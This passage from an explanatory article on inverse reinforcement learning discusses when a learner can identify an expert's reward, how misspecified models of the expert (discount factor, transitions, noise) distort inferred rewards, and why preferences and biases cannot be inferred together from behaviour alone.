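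None of this matters to a learner that plans optimally in the same environment. But if the action now leads to Y 60% of the time, the three pairs are worth 5, 6 and −194. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, the learned reward can imply any expected reward. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the only remaining ambiguity is shaping, which can still cause failures when the learner stores the shaped reward by action.

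Recorded trajectories add further ambiguity about the reward because they contain no information about transitions that the expert cannot reach. An optimal expert may also avoid many states that it could reach, which leaves the rewards there almost unconstrained. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stresses this second case because differences in those rewards can change the optimal policy.

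Planning may also be imperfect. The learner then has to choose between suboptimal policies, so it needs a reward that ranks all policies correctly. It can recover such a reward from a Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy expert, but not from an optimal one. For example, an optimal expert that always goes to B reveals the best policy but not whether ending up in A is worse than ending up in C.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

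The results so far assume that the learner knows how the expert turns its reward into choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the learner's model of the expert can be before the inferred reward has different optimal policies from the true one. A learner that assumes an optimal expert has no guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. But a learner that assumes a Boltzmann expert infers a reward with the right optimal policies for any expert that, in each state, takes every action with some probability and the best ones most often.

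This condition covers careless experts but not those with a systematic bias. An expert that values state B but nearly always moves violates the condition in B, because its most frequent action there is the wrong one. A learner whose reward function is unrestricted would infer that the expert is rewarded for moving.

If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum-causal-entropy model only a wrong weight on entropy. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2023), Skalse and Abate call the result for the discount factor somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose this factor arbitrarily and its correct value is hard to establish afterwards.

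Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the discount factor can do a great deal of damage. In 2022 they had presumed that it would do little. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they remove the effects of shaping and of redistributing reward among next states, scale both rewards to the same length and halve the distance that remains. At 0 the rewards rank all policies identically, at 0.5 they are essentially unrelated, and at 1 they rank policies in opposite order. If there is any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one.

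The two-state example shows how this can happen. Let the expert go to B 80% of the time with λ = 1 and a true discount factor of 0.9, and let the learner assume 0.89. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, one reward that fits has v(A) = 1,000 and v(B) = 0:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| In A | 108.39 | 999.78 |
| In B | −0.22 | −891.61 |

With a discount factor of 0.89, an agent in A earns 998 by going to B and staying there, and 985 by staying in A. With the true factor of 0.9, it still earns 998 by going to B, but 1,084 by staying in A. A planner that uses the learned reward with the correct discount factor therefore stays in A, although the expert prefers going to B.

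This reward is contrived, since it explains a mild preference with values of nearly a thousand. A learner that knew the reward depended only on the state would infer a gap of 1.56 instead of 1.54, a negligible error. The theorem covers the worst case over all rewards, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may avoid that case. But the expert's reward has to satisfy the restriction, and the learner may be unable to check whether it does.

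They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order. This again happens in special cases, such as when the expert is almost indifferent between A and B. With β = 1, the expert goes to B with probability 50.02% if B's reward is higher by 0.001, and 49.98% if A's is higher by the same amount, so a slight error in estimating this probability can reverse the inferred preference. Such a reversal is much less likely when the expert has clear preferences and a simple reward.

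Evidence on more realistic errors is mixed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong belief about which options the person had can be catastrophic. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds that omitting states from a model can make beliefs and constraints look like preferences. For example, if the model omits a road closure, a driver who takes the detour seems to prefer the longer route.

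### Preferences and irrationality cannot be inferred together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn both an expert's reward and the expert's biases from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R and a "planner" p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

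Every reward is then possible, because some planner turns it into π. For the expert that goes to B and stays there, the candidates include these:

- It wants to be in B and plans well.
- It wants to avoid B and always chooses the worst available plan.
- It wants nothing and would behave this way whatever its reward.
- It gets a reward for each action it happens to take, and looks only one step ahead.

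Observing the expert in more environments does not help when the planner is unknown, because some choice of planner can explain the new behaviour as easily as the old. It helps in the theorem of Cao and colleagues because their observer knows the planner. An agent that tries to serve a person whose planner is unknown also risks a large loss. Whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

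When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward yields the expert's policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. But a very short program can turn the policy into a planner that follows it regardless of the reward, or into a reward for doing whatever the expert does. These useless explanations are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra symbols, so preferring simple explanations cannot distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

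They then argue that a sensible explanation is more complex, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Studies of anchoring, for example, found that people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order in which they are asked questions.

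Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture. The formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what makes a language reasonable. But the problem remains without the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the useless explanations either.

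### Adding assumptions or other data

People do infer each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and that a learner needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. For example, assuming that people usually choose what they prefer would exclude the fully reversed explanation, but it would not settle which choices are mistakes.

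Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about short delays. This works only if their list of possible biases is roughly right. Shah and colleagues instead start from a nearly rational planner and adjust it to the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work promising, but Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties.

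An agent's internal workings are another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but inspecting her decision procedure would show whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. The observer still has to know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

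Asking people to compare examples of behaviour can supply more information than watching them. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person's comparisons of short fragments have Boltzmann noise with a known β, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Noise helps here, as it does with demonstrations, because comparisons without mistakes reveal only how the person ranks the fragments. The result requires unlimited answers and the right model of the noise, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. The *Primer* adds that answering such questions takes more effort from the person.

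### How much identification each aim needs

A learner can copy the expert in the same environment without identifying the true reward. It is enough to match the expert's occupancy measure or to find any reward whose optimal policy is the expert's. Avoiding the expert's mistakes requires a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model can provide such a reward even when it describes the expert somewhat inaccurately, provided the expert's most frequent choices are the best ones.

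Whether a learned reward transfers to a new setting depends on what changes. If only the starting state changes, the learner needs nothing more as long as it already has the right optimal policies from every state. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, it generally needs the reward up to a constant, or with a shaping term that it recomputes from the actual next state. The learner can get this from a second environment or from a correct restriction on the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors on the reward's sparsity and rank for this purpose.

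Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that transfer is guaranteed if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the reward is not fully identified. Like the 2026 sample bounds for active IRL, this guarantee assumes a correct model of how the expert chooses actions.

Explaining an agent requires the most information. The observer needs the reward itself, its scale if the strength of a preference matters, and a correct account of the agent's mistakes, which behaviour alone cannot supply. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) says that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Skalse and Abate therefore recommend examining learned rewards carefully before relying on them and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.
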